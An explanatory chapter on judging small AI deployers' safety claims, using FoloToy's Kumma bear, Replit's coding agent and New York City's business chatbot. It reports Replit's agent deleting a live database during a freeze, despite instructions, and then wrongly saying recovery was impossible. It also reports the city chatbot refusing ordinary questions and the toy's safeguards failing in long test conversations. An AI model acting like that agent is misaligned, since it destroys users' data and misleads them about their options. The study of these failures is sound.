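# Evidence for Safety Claims Made by Small AI Deployers About Their Own Systems

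## Small AI deployers and the case of the Kumma teddy bear

Most firms that sell a product with a chatbot inside pay another company for the use of its model. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral train large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and sell access to them over the internet. The firm selling the product writes instructions for the model, adds a microphone or a web page, and sells the result as a toy, a tutor, a note-taker or a customer-service line. Eventually it tells people that the product is safe, or that a fault someone found has been fixed, and they have to decide how much to believe it.

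The second company is a *deployer*, a person or firm that puts an AI system into use with customers, staff or the public, usually on a model it did not train. The *model supplier* is the company that provides the underlying model. The *application* is the whole product the user interacts with, made up of the model, instructions, filters, data sources, tools and interface. A supplier may have tested its model extensively, but customers use the application, and the same model can behave well in one application and badly in another.

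A small deployer has few staff, no safety team and a rented model. Some are so small that they are hard to find. In November 2026 the BBC tested an AI plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a self-harm crisis message. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that nobody could establish who makes the toy.

### What a small deployer controls

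A deployer controls quite a lot about how its application behaves. It writes the instructions, which are hidden text that the model receives before the user's first words ("you are a friendly bear talking to a young child"). It can also choose the model, filter what goes in and what comes out, decide which data sources the application may use, and monitor real conversations for trouble.

Toymakers have used these controls very differently. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, compared several AI toys. The robot Miko 3 kept almost nothing in memory from one prompt to the next, so a long conversation could not drift. This made it duller as a companion, but probably safer. Curio, which makes a talking rocket called Grok (no relation to Elon Musk's chatbot), stored transcripts for 90 days and let parents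 read them. FoloToy, the Singapore company behind a teddy bear called Kumma, let customers choose the model from a menu on a website.

The deployer cannot inspect the model's training or stop the supplier from changing or withdrawing the model. Suppliers often let customers stay on a dated version for a while, but the supplier decides when to retire it. The deployer also inherits some of the model's weaknesses. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by Murray and colleagues that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A toymaker can respond by capping the length of a conversation, but it cannot repair the model. The family that buys the toy has even less control. Pendley (2026) warned shoppers in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that the bear they buy in November may change by February.

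### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

"If a toy breaks, we know it right away," Teresa Murray of PIRG told ConsumerAffairs in *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*, but a chatbot that talks to a child in a way the parents would not approve of may go unnoticed. *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, explains what happens to a market when buyers cannot judge quality. In an invented example, half of all AI bears are safe and worth $100 to a parent, and half are unsafe and worth $20. A parent who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60. If a safe bear costs $80 to build and test, its maker loses money on every sale and leaves the market. Parents can guess that only unsafe bears remain, so they will then pay only $20. The careful maker cannot solve this by saying "child safety is our priority," because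 a careless firm can say the same thing just as easily. Economists call such a message *cheap talk* because it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot check it.

Even true safety claims can be uninformative. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested AI toys in January 2026. Every toy had guardrails around sensitive topics, and its maker could truthfully have said so, but 27% of the toys' outputs were still not appropriate for children.

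Akerlof's story fits AI toys imperfectly, because his used-car dealer knows which cars are bad, while a small deployer on a rented model may not know what its bear will say forty minutes into a conversation. The asymmetry lies more in who could find out, since the firm can run thousands of test conversations and read its own logs, while a parent has only one bear and an evening to test it. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child, but the same question gets different answers on different occasions, so one hour without problems is weak evidence about the next hundred.

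Akerlof expected institutions such as guarantees and brand names to develop to counter the problem. Retailers can also help by screening the products they sell. In December 2026, Amazon began pulling many AI toys from its store and announced strict checks on future ones (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). Parents who bought a Kumma a year earlier had no such checks to rely on.

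### What PIRG found in November 2025

Kumma is a soft bear with a speaker zipped inside. It cost $99 and ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already somewhat old. PIRG bought it and three other toys, one of which could not hold an internet connection long enough to be tested. Adult testers asked each toy a list of questions at the start of a conversation and again later in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

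When asked about sex, drugs and violence without any lead-up, all three working toys tended to dodge the questions, though Kumma usually offered some information before changing the subject. It gave information about dangerous objects much more freely, telling the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In the long conversations, its safeguards broke down. Once a tester had brought up a sexual topic, the bear's replies grew more explicit and introduced new themes, including role-play scenarios that nobody had asked about. Curio's rocket also seems to have relied partly on OpenAI's technology, but it kept to its limits better in long conversations, so the model alone does not explain Kumma's behaviour.

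Kumma told testers where to find knives and pills, and had sexual conversations with them, on its default setting, GPT-4o. It gave its worst answer about lighting matches, a numbered list of steps, after the testers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral. Because the bear could run on at least two models, fixing its behavior with one would not necessarily have fixed its behavior with the other.

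PIRG's evidence was very good proof that the bear could fail. PIRG printed long extracts, named the settings and described its method, and anyone could have bought the same bear for $99 and repeated the test. The evidence was much weaker as a measure of how often the bear failed. Murray and colleagues call the printed answers "simply a sample" and give no failure rate, meaning the share of conversations under stated conditions that went wrong. They also concede that a child would be unlikely to ask about "kink", the word that set off one of the worst exchanges. Without a failure rate from November, nobody could later say how much the bear had improved.

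FoloToy, for its part, had not promised much. Murray and colleagues note that, unlike some competitors, it made no claim on its website to robust guardrails. It did claim that a parent dashboard let adults monitor a child's experience, and PIRG found no sign that it worked. (That sort of claim an outsider can check with a single purchase.)

### Suspension and a "full week" of review

PIRG published its report on 13 November. The next day, it announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*. The suspension is well supported because OpenAI confirmed it to the press, as OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports. But *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) notes that OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension,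 so outsiders could not tell what FoloToy had to do to regain access.

FoloToy also suspended sales. Futurism reporter Landymore quoted a statement in which the company's marketing director, Hugo Wu, spoke of suspending "the affected product", but the company wrote to PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products and was starting a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit". Anyone could check whether sales had stopped by trying to order a bear, but the audit was internal, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account of it.

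Before the end of the month, FoloToy announced that it was restoring sales of the bear after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". It said it had upgraded its content moderation and deployed new safety rules through its cloud system. It also correctly pointed out, as Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* reports, that it was the only one of the three companies in PIRG's test to have suspended sales.

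R.J. Cross, one of the PIRG authors, told Landymore in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market* that a week seemed short, but that "the real question is if the products perform better than before". Cross was right to put performance ahead of the review's length. A week-long review is not necessarily inadequate, because a small firm can swap a model or tighten a filter in an afternoon and run many automated test conversations overnight. But the announcement gave only the review's length and general subject, so an outsider could not tell how many conversations FoloToy had tested, how long they ran, who judged the answers, or whether the tests covered the Mistral setting.

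### Which model was in the bear?

After Kumma returned to sale, outsiders could not establish which model it used. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, offered in FoloToy's web portal. He took this to mean that OpenAI had restored the company's access, and suspected that the overhaul consisted largely of replacing GPT-4o. Neither company answered his questions, and he could not determine which model the bear used by default. But the news agency AFP, in *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, published by eNCA, reported from FoloToy's website that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance. Engadget noticed that the new product listing, which had once advertised GPT-4o, no longer named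 any model. Two weeks later, Harding wrote that the bear used GPT-4o mini.

These reports may not contradict each other. A bear with a menu of models could use a ByteDance model by default and offer OpenAI models as alternatives, and a model's presence on the menu does not prove that it still works. FoloToy's later *Building AI Toys for Families* states that the company's toys do not rely on any single provider by default, and that system-level rules, which users cannot change, keep children safe whatever the underlying model does.

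One could test that claim by asking the bear the same questions under every model it offers. The claim is bold, because the bear's behavior in November varied so much from one model to another. If the default model had changed, any improvement might have come from the new model instead of the new rules, in which case it could disappear the next time the model changed.

Suppliers do not always know either. Harding asked OpenAI about the Smart AI Bunny, a toy that its Chinese maker, Alilo, advertised as running on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain. PIRG's president, Park (2026), objects that AI companies are outsourcing child safety to firms "we know nothing about". PIRG raised this complaint with the suppliers in March 2026.

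### The retest and "better behaved"

PIRG tested Kumma again and reported the result in a follow-up study of AI toys in December 2025. The study covered four toys and five topics, including dangerous content, privacy and parental controls, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. Harding reported that Kumma no longer taught children how to light matches or explained kinks, the two most notorious faults from November. Because PIRG was not the seller, its finding was more useful to a buyer than anything FoloToy had said about itself.

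Harding gives no results for the other faults on November's list, such as giving directions to knives and pills, or for how the bear behaved over a full hour. Those faults may also be gone, but fixing two faults doesn't show that the rest were fixed. PIRG acknowledged FoloToy's changes, but its wider advice was that parents "should think carefully before bringing these toys home" (quoted in Combs, 2025, *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns*). Days later, two US senators wrote to six AI toymakers with their concerns, and Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, lists FoloToy among the recipients.

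In its December account, FoloToy quotes PIRG's verdict from the retest that Kumma was "better behaved" and calls this "meaningful external validation" that stronger safeguards can improve real-world outcomes. To its credit, the company links to PIRG's report, so readers can check the quotation, and adds that no AI toy is ever finished. It also presents the pause in sales as a free choice that no regulator required. No regulator is reported to have required it, but the supplier of the bear's default model had cut off FoloToy's access the day after PIRG's report, and outsiders cannot know what FoloToy would have done if it had kept access.

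"Better behaved" compares Kumma with its own earlier behavior, which included discussing bondage with testers, so the phrase could describe a toy that fails half as often or one that never fails. It supports a modest fix claim (a statement that a known fault is gone, or reduced to a stated level), namely that on some date, under whichever model was then running, Kumma did better than before on PIRG's questions. FoloToy could also have read the most damaging November prompts in PIRG's published report. Either a thorough repair or a filter that caught the words "match" and "kink" would have produced the improvement Harding describes.

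## What the claim "we fixed it" asserts

FoloToy announced a week-long review of Kumma and later quoted PIRG's verdict that the bear was "better behaved". The two statements need different evidence. The simplest way to distinguish such claims is to ask what would prove each one false.

One bad conversation refutes an *absolute* claim, such as "our bear is safe". A *comparative* claim, such as "our bear is safer than it was in November", can be true despite many bad conversations if the old bear had more, so refuting it requires measuring both versions under the same conditions. A *rate* claim, such as "fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations turn sexual", can also be true despite one bad conversation, and testing it requires a great many conversations. A *process* claim, such as "we ran an audit", is false only if no audit took place, so nothing the bear says to a child can refute it. A *fix*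 claim, such as "the fault is gone", is false if somebody can still produce the fault. If the firm claimed only to have reduced the fault to some level, the claim is false if the failure rate is above that level.

A firm under criticism has good reason to prefer process claims, which describe what it did, because they stay true however the product behaves. Suppose a toymaker runs 500 test conversations, finds that its bear discusses sex in 60 of them, and adds a filter. The filter catches only the obvious words, so the bear would still fail in 40 conversations out of 500, but nobody repeats the test. The firm announces that it has "completed a thorough safety audit and deployed stronger protections". The announcement is true even though the bear still fails 8% of the time. Parents who conclude that the fault is gone are inferring something the firm did not claim.

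### Six premises

Spelled out in full, "we fixed it" makes six assertions:

1. The firm reproduced the fault.
2. It found the cause.
3. It made a change.
4. The fault is now absent, or below a stated rate, under stated conditions.
5. The change caused no new fault, such as refusing legitimate requests.
6. The result survives later updates.

A fault can disappear without anyone having reproduced or understood it, but a firm that skipped those steps has less reason to think the fault is gone or will stay gone. A claim with six parts is also easy to get wrong. If each part independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 53% chance that all six were true.

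To show that it reproduced the fault, a firm needs a transcript, the model and settings it used, and the number of attempts it made. But a firm that makes 20 attempts to reproduce a fault that appears in 1 conversation in 200 will fail about 90% of the time, so "we couldn't reproduce it" is a poor reason to close a complaint. A firm also shouldn't always wait to reproduce a fault before acting. If a parent sends in a recording of a toy explaining how to light matches, the firm should switch the toy off before trying to reproduce the fault.

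The best evidence that something caused a fault is that the fault comes and goes with it. For example, the bear misbehaves when the firm restores the old instructions and stops when the firm puts the new ones back. A deployer can usually explain why its own application let a particular sentence through, even though nobody can fully explain why the language model produced it, and a deployer that rents its model can't even look inside. The filter may, for instance, have checked the child's messages but never the bear's replies.

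The easiest thing for a firm to prove is that it made a change, since a dated version history is enough, but this doesn't show that the change fixed the problem. Publishing the details of a change can help people get around a filter, so a firm may reasonably show those details only to a reviewer.

Customers care most about whether the fault is gone. The evidence for that is a *held-out test*, which compares the old and new versions under the same conditions on prompts that weren't used to design the fix. No number of clean conversations can prove that the fault will never occur, but a firm can make a narrower claim, such as a maximum failure rate in hour-long conversations on a named model, and run enough conversations to support it. A harder problem is that adult testers don't talk like four-year-olds, so a failure rate measured in their conversations may be precise but a poor guide to real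 use.

A fix could stop a bear from explaining matches by making it change the subject whenever it is asked anything. To rule out that sort of repair, the firm can give ordinary requests to both versions and compare how many each one refuses. This test only catches the side effects the firm thought to look for, which is one reason to keep watching complaints after the release.

A test run today cannot prove that the fix will still work after later updates. The supplier may retire the model, or the firm may rewrite its instructions to the model for an unrelated reason. The firm can commit to rerunning the same tests after every change, and it can put a date and a model name on its claim. This reassures people less than "fixed" does, but it lets them tell when the claim is out of date.

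### Structural and behavioural fixes

Some fixes need much less testing than others. A *structural* fix removes a permission, tool or connection that the application needs to cause the harm. A *behavioural* fix adds instructions or filters that make the harm less likely. If FoloToy removed the Mistral model from Kumma's menu, anyone could confirm this by opening the menu. Testing an instruction not to discuss matches would require asking the bear about them many times and in many ways. A keyword filter falls between the two, because inspection can confirm that the word "match" is on the list but not that the bear will avoid the subject.

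Replit, a company much larger than FoloToy, announced fixes of both kinds in July 2025. It sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent when it deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself.

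Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion "should never be possible" and that Replit had started separating its databases "to prevent this categorically" (SFist, 2025). Until then, Replit apps had used one database for both experiments and live customer data. Under the new design, the agent would work on a development database and could not alter the production database, which held customers' data. Masad also announced better rollback and a mode for planning without changing the code.

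A structural fix can justify a word as strong as "categorically". If the agent has no means of writing to the live database, nobody needs to know why it issued the delete command. The fix therefore doesn't depend on the explanation in circulation, that the agent had "panicked" at empty query results. That explanation came from the agent's own output, and a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV reported, but Replit had already begun rolling out the separation. A behavioural fix should have waited for the postmortem, but the cause that mattered here, an agent with write access to live data, was already plain.

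For a while, the claim was not true for every customer. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was still in beta and would reach all users within weeks. Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a summary of Replit's own post, says the beta covered new apps first. At that stage, the comparative claim "a safer way" was easier to defend than "categorically".

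Customers can now check the separation themselves. Replit's documentation states that the agent "is not able to modify the production database" and explains how to confirm which database an app uses. The customer looks for a recent live record in the production database, compares that database's address with the one in the published app's settings, and checks whether the app connects to another database. If it does, the app may be storing its data outside the database that Replit protects.

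Publishing an update leaves another gap, because Replit then applies to the live database any structural changes the agent made in development, including deleted columns and tables. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the customer to approve them, so the last safeguard here is a person reading a warning. In an undated and unconfirmed forum post, *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a user complained that the agent had deleted a customer's database twice. Another user wondered whether the live app was still running on its development database. The exchange proves very little, but it suggests first checking which database the live app uses.

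Lemkin's other complaints were harder to settle by inspection. He had told the agent eleven times, in capitals, not to make changes. SaaStr welcomed the separate databases but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's internal documentation, to stop it from telling customers their data was beyond recovery. SaaStr wrote that the agent would now "presumably" describe the recovery options accurately, and the hedge was fair because one can only check by asking the agent repeatedly.

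Even a structural fix needs to be checked again when the product changes. In October 2026 Replit launched an agent that monitors live apps. *Replit Monitoring Agent* (Cortright, 2026) explains that the agent can diagnose a fault, write and validate a repair and, if the customer has switched on auto-publishing, deploy the repair without waiting for anyone. The announcement does not explain whether the customer must still approve a repair that changes the structure of the database. Replit may well have considered this, but a customer who checked the permissions in 2025 has a reason to check them again.

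### New York City's business chatbot

Wrong answers are harder to fix structurally than forbidden actions, because no permission setting can block a chatbot that writes its own answers from producing false sentences while still allowing true ones.

New York City's government launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service. The following March, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that it had told businesses they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. Days later Mayor Eric Adams responded, "We're identifying what the problems are, we're gonna fix them." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that he also said he had given the whole story to the team. Starting there was sensible, but the published questions could then no longer serve as a held-out test.

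The journalists retested the chatbot that same week. The visible change was more prominent disclaimers. The page now warned visitors not to treat the responses as professional advice, but when the reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. They also asked it twice, in identical words, whether tenants can withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, and both answers differed drastically from the one it had given a tenant attorney. Sherin Shibu, who tested it for *Entrepreneur*, also found several inaccuracies. These retests came very early, and Adams had promised a fix but had not claimed to have finished it, so they show mainly that the disclaimers had not corrected the answers.

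The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) is more damaging, because by the end of that year the city had had well over a year to fix the chatbot. Auditors asked it about business trash disposal, and it refused to answer. When they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. Officials acknowledged the inconsistency and correctly pointed out that generative AI does not always produce the same information. Because of this variation, one correct answer is poor evidence of a repair.

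The chatbot had also begun refusing reasonable questions. The city's own analysis found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 user questions it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had improved some answers but also seemed to have limited the kinds of questions the chatbot would take. The city seems to have replaced some wrong answers with refusals, but the evidence is inconclusive because the city had also widened the chatbot's subject matter in March 2025 and kept updating its data.

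The city's technology office defended itself with a rate claim and a process claim. The rate claim was that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the wrong number, and that dividing by the number of questions users had asked would give between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The process claim was that the office already did red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an application fail. As proof, it supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The auditors complained that the page lacked detail, but the test's date is a bigger problem. Even if the process claim is true, a 2023 test cannot show that the city fixed faults that journalists reported in 2024.

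In February 2026 the city took the chatbot down. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and wanted to save the money. Removal is a structural fix too, and anyone could confirm it by visiting the web page.

### What medical-device makers have to show

Medical device makers, who have worked under rules about fixes for decades, distinguish a *correction*, which repairs the particular thing that went wrong, from a *corrective action*, which removes the cause so that the fault does not recur. A *preventive action* removes the cause of a fault that has not happened yet. Restoring Lemkin's records was a correction, and separating the databases was a corrective action. If a competitor had separated its own databases after reading about Lemkin, that would have been a preventive action.

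Until February 2026, the US rule (reproduced by FindLaw) required device manufacturers to investigate the cause of a fault, identify the action needed, and verify or validate that the action was "effective and does not adversely affect the finished device". The current rule, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), incorporates the international standard ISO 13485 and has applied since 2 February 2026, according to Greenlight Guru's *ISO 13485*. The standard's clause on corrective action, reproduced in *ISO 13485:2016 REFERENCE*, also requires firms to determine causes and check that the remedy does no harm. ISO 13485 Expert, a guide to the standard, lists an effectiveness check among the required steps. A device maker therefore has to produce evidence for most of the six premises, and an inspector can ask to see it.

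Inspectors have found fixes that did not solve the problem. In a warning letter excerpted by Ofni Systems, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that a manufacturer had responded to failing resistors with a software update that could detect a failure but would not prevent one. In another Ofni Systems excerpt, a firm had opened corrective actions over gaps in staff training, but its files did not document the cause or any check that the remedy worked. Either firm could truthfully have said that it had taken action.

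These rules do not cover a teddy bear, and a full quality system would be too much work for a company of five people. But the standard requires action in proportion to the effects of the fault, and guidance from an international group of device regulators, GHTF (2010), likewise ties the effort to the risk. The paperwork can be short. OpenRegulatory's *List of CAPAs*, a free template for corrective and preventive actions, is a table with one row per problem and columns for the root cause, the action, any adverse implications, the verification and the effectiveness. A chatbot firm could copy it in an afternoon. It should not follow the sample entry too closely, though, because that entry closes the case after seven days even though its test of effectiveness is that the same problem does not recur for a year.

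### Two firms, one statement

Two hypothetical toymakers, Alder and Birch, sell AI toy bears with the same fault, and both announce, "We identified the issue and have fixed it." Alder reproduced the fault, changed its filter, saw the bear fail again on held-out conversations, and kept working until the failures stopped. Birch added a line to the bear's instructions and did not test the change.

If Birch's one line happened to work, its bear is now as safe as Alder's and its statement is just as true, although Birch had no way of knowing that. Suppose fixes made Alder's way work 95% of the time and fixes made Birch's way work 50% of the time. A parent who thinks both kinds of firm are equally common, and cannot tell which kind wrote the statement, should put the chance of a working fix at about 73%.

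Alder can do better by publishing what Birch doesn't have, such as the test conversations, the failure counts before and after the change, the model and the date. If Birch made all of this up, or wrote that "tests show" the bear is fixed, it would be lying about specific events rather than just being vague, and a former employee or anyone who reran the conversations could catch the lie.

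## Safety-washing and the gap between published principles and practice

Birch, the toymaker that announced a fix without testing it, let parents believe the fix had been tested, though no one could show that it had lied. This is *safety-washing*, giving an impression of safety that practice or evidence does not support. The word is modelled on *greenwashing*, the older term for companies making themselves look kinder to the environment than they are.

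Safety-washing is easily confused with several related terms. One is *ethics-washing*, which concerns values. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term for treating ethics as a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. The company has a values page, but its release schedule and partnerships determine what it does. A toymaker that publishes principles for childhood and never consults them is ethics-washing, even if its toy bear behaves perfectly.

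"AI-washing" usually means overstating what AI does in a product. *AI-washing* (2025), which examines how consumers judge the practice, notes that current usage is limited to exaggerated claims of AI use. A toy bear that plays recorded phrases but is labeled "AI-powered" would qualify. Regulators have acted against firms over such claims. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) extends the term to concealed risks and to ethics pledges with no policy, board or audits behind them. The narrow sense is more useful because a firm can exaggerate its technology while being honest about the dangers.

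*Audit-washing* means citing an audit to make a claim credible when the audit does not support it. The audit may be real, but it covered the wrong thing, or outsiders cannot find out what it covered. This is hard to identify from outside. For example, a security firm carried out a penetration test (an attempt to break in, as a hacker would) on Breeze, the AI agents that customers can build with HubSpot's business software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found no published methodology or results. That does not show that HubSpot did anything wrong, and the test may have been excellent. But a customer who worries that the agent will email the wrong client can't tell whether the testers checked for that. A seal or certificate can leave customers with the same uncertainty.

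### A founder who believes her fix works

Suppose a founder adds a line to her AI toy bear's instructions one evening, asks it three questions, gets good answers and posts "We fixed it." Is she safety-washing if she fully believes the claim?

The post is safety-washing by the definition above, because parents who read it will assume that she checked the fix properly, and she didn't. She was sincere, but that is almost no evidence that the bear is safe.

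Now suppose a second founder runs 300 held-out conversations, sees no failures and publishes exactly that. A month later, her bear is found to fail in 1 conversation in 500, a fault that a test of 300 conversations would miss more than half the time. Her error, if she made one, was honest, because she claimed no more than her evidence supported. The two founders differ in how well their statements matched the evidence they had at the time, regardless of how the bears behave later.

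Keeping intent in the definition of safety-washing would make the term hard to apply, because outsiders can't observe intent and critics would need internal evidence, such as leaked emails. It would also favour founders who avoid testing, since they can go on sincerely believing that their systems are safe. There is still a reasonable case for requiring intent, because "washing" sounds like an accusation of fraud, which seems harsh when someone is merely overconfident.

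Intent still matters for how much to blame the firm, and *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* treats intentional deception and misleading communication separately. The first founder deserves the milder verdict, but she is harder to excuse if she leaves the post up after someone asks for her test results. She could have avoided the problem by writing "We changed the bear's instructions last night and are still testing."

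### Sixteen companies and their White House commitments

Researchers have mostly looked for such gaps at large companies. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on topics including red-teaming, public reporting and research on social risks. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

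The average company scored a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. Every company had reported its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Companies did much worse on the commitment to offer rewards to outsiders who report faults, where the average was 34.4% and half of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming that covered all the risks on the White House's list.

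A score of zero meant that the researchers had found no sufficient public evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had promised to do these things but mostly had not promised to publish proof, so a secretive company could have kept every promise and still scored badly. The scores are useful for judging how much an outsider can verify, but they don't measure how well the companies behaved.

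Some companies also scored well on commitments that didn't apply to them. Fourteen got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Eleven scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, although some signatories largely don't develop models. A small deployer that copied the commitments onto its website would have the same problem, since it has no weights to protect. It would do better to promise something about its own application and name the evidence that would show it had kept the promise. Wang and colleagues similarly advise governments that commitments should be precise, fit the company's place in the supply chain and be verifiable by the public.

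Published principles can also change. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on the Future of Life Institute's latest grades for AI companies. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and four of the nine companies it graded did not answer its survey, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the companies' old and new policies. A deployer whose safety page relies on its supplier's policy should check that policy periodically for changes.

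### What the chatbots said about themselves

In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, a George Washington University study, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and technical documents from all but xAI. They then tried to get closer to practice by asking each company's chatbot five questions about its training, such as how it had learned to respect users' rights.

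The researchers counted 391 uses of terms such as "fair", "privacy" and "accountable" among about 97,900 words in the technical documents. Nearly half (184) were "safe" or "safety". They give the 391 uses as .004% of the total words, and George Washington University's press release, *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), repeats that figure. The correct figure is 0.4%, a hundred times as high.

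Neither percentage is much evidence of how a company behaves. Nobody knows what share of a technical report a responsible company would devote to these words, and more of them are easy to add. DeepSeek's document mentioned safety once, but Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that the company's researchers later described their training methods in a peer-reviewed paper, which some analysts might see as a strong commitment to responsible AI. The paper was certainly more useful to outsiders than another paragraph about values would have been.

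The chatbots' answers are weaker evidence still. All four described measures such as filtered data and human feedback, but mostly gave few specifics. A chatbot also has no reliable record of its own training to consult, just as Replit's agent had no special insight into why it deleted a database. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026), a follow-up that put new questions to older and newer models, concedes that chatbots are "not designed to provide verified information about their own systems". It argues that consistent answers still reveal what a company prioritised in training. They may, but a company could also train a chatbot to recite good principles whatever the company's own practices are.

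They could not find who, among the staff, managers or board, was accountable for responsible AI on any of the four companies' websites. This was their firmest finding, and it did not depend on a chatbot. A five-person toymaker could do better than all four companies on this point by publishing the name and email address of the person responsible.

### Thirty agents and 135 empty fields

The AI Agent Index comes closer to the small deployer's situation. It covers agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, such as making bookings or updating customer records. Most of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often rented from another company. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields of information about each of 30 agents, using public sources up to the end of 2025 and corrections from the developers.

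Eight of the fields concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents were empty. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent itself. This matters because an agent's tools and permissions can cause harm that no test of the underlying model would reveal.

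Most of the gaps were in safety. Of the 1,350 fields, 227 were empty, including 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%) and 92 of the 1,110 others (about 8%). Companies evidently can document a product when doing so helps to sell it. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, but often no published safety evaluation.

Staufer and colleagues call this pattern "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which companies publish high-level safety frameworks but release the evidence selectively. The label seems fair for a company that publishes a long framework and no results. It fits less well for the developers of the ten agents that had no documented framework, since a firm that publishes nothing about safety has done little to give the impression that its system is safe.

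The researchers marked an empty field "none found" where they could find no public information, and "none" only where they had confirmed absence. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents replied in substance. They did not test how any agent behaved. The empty fields therefore show what a diligent buyer would fail to find, and some companies may have done good work without publishing it.

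The index includes no toys or tutors, because it covers only general-purpose agents that attracted heavy public interest or came from a developer that was prominent or worth at least a billion dollars. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller agents may show different patterns. Small firms have fewer people to write safety documents, but also fewer lawyers to block them. Apple came last in the White House scoring, so size is clearly not the only factor.

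### Scores that rise without any safety work

A company can also publish real numbers that mislead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as passing off general improvements in capability as progress on safety. The paper combined each of 26 chat models' results on knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score, then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on supposed safety benchmarks.

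Scores on safety benchmarks often rose with models' general capability. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used to measure how well models match human preferences, the correlation with capability was 78.7%, where 100% would mean that the test and the capability measure ranked models identically. A developer could therefore expect a higher score from training a bigger model, without doing any safety work.

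Those models (Llama-3 and Mixtral were among the best) are long out of date, and the exact correlations are of only historical interest, but the problem remains. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety metrics can improve while the property they are meant to represent remains uncertain.

The 2024 complaint about presenting general progress as safety progress needs some adjusting for deployers. If a toymaker switches to a newer model and its bear stops explaining how to light matches, parents have no reason to mind that the improvement came from general progress. They should mind if the toymaker advertises the supplier's benchmark score as though it were a test result for the bear.

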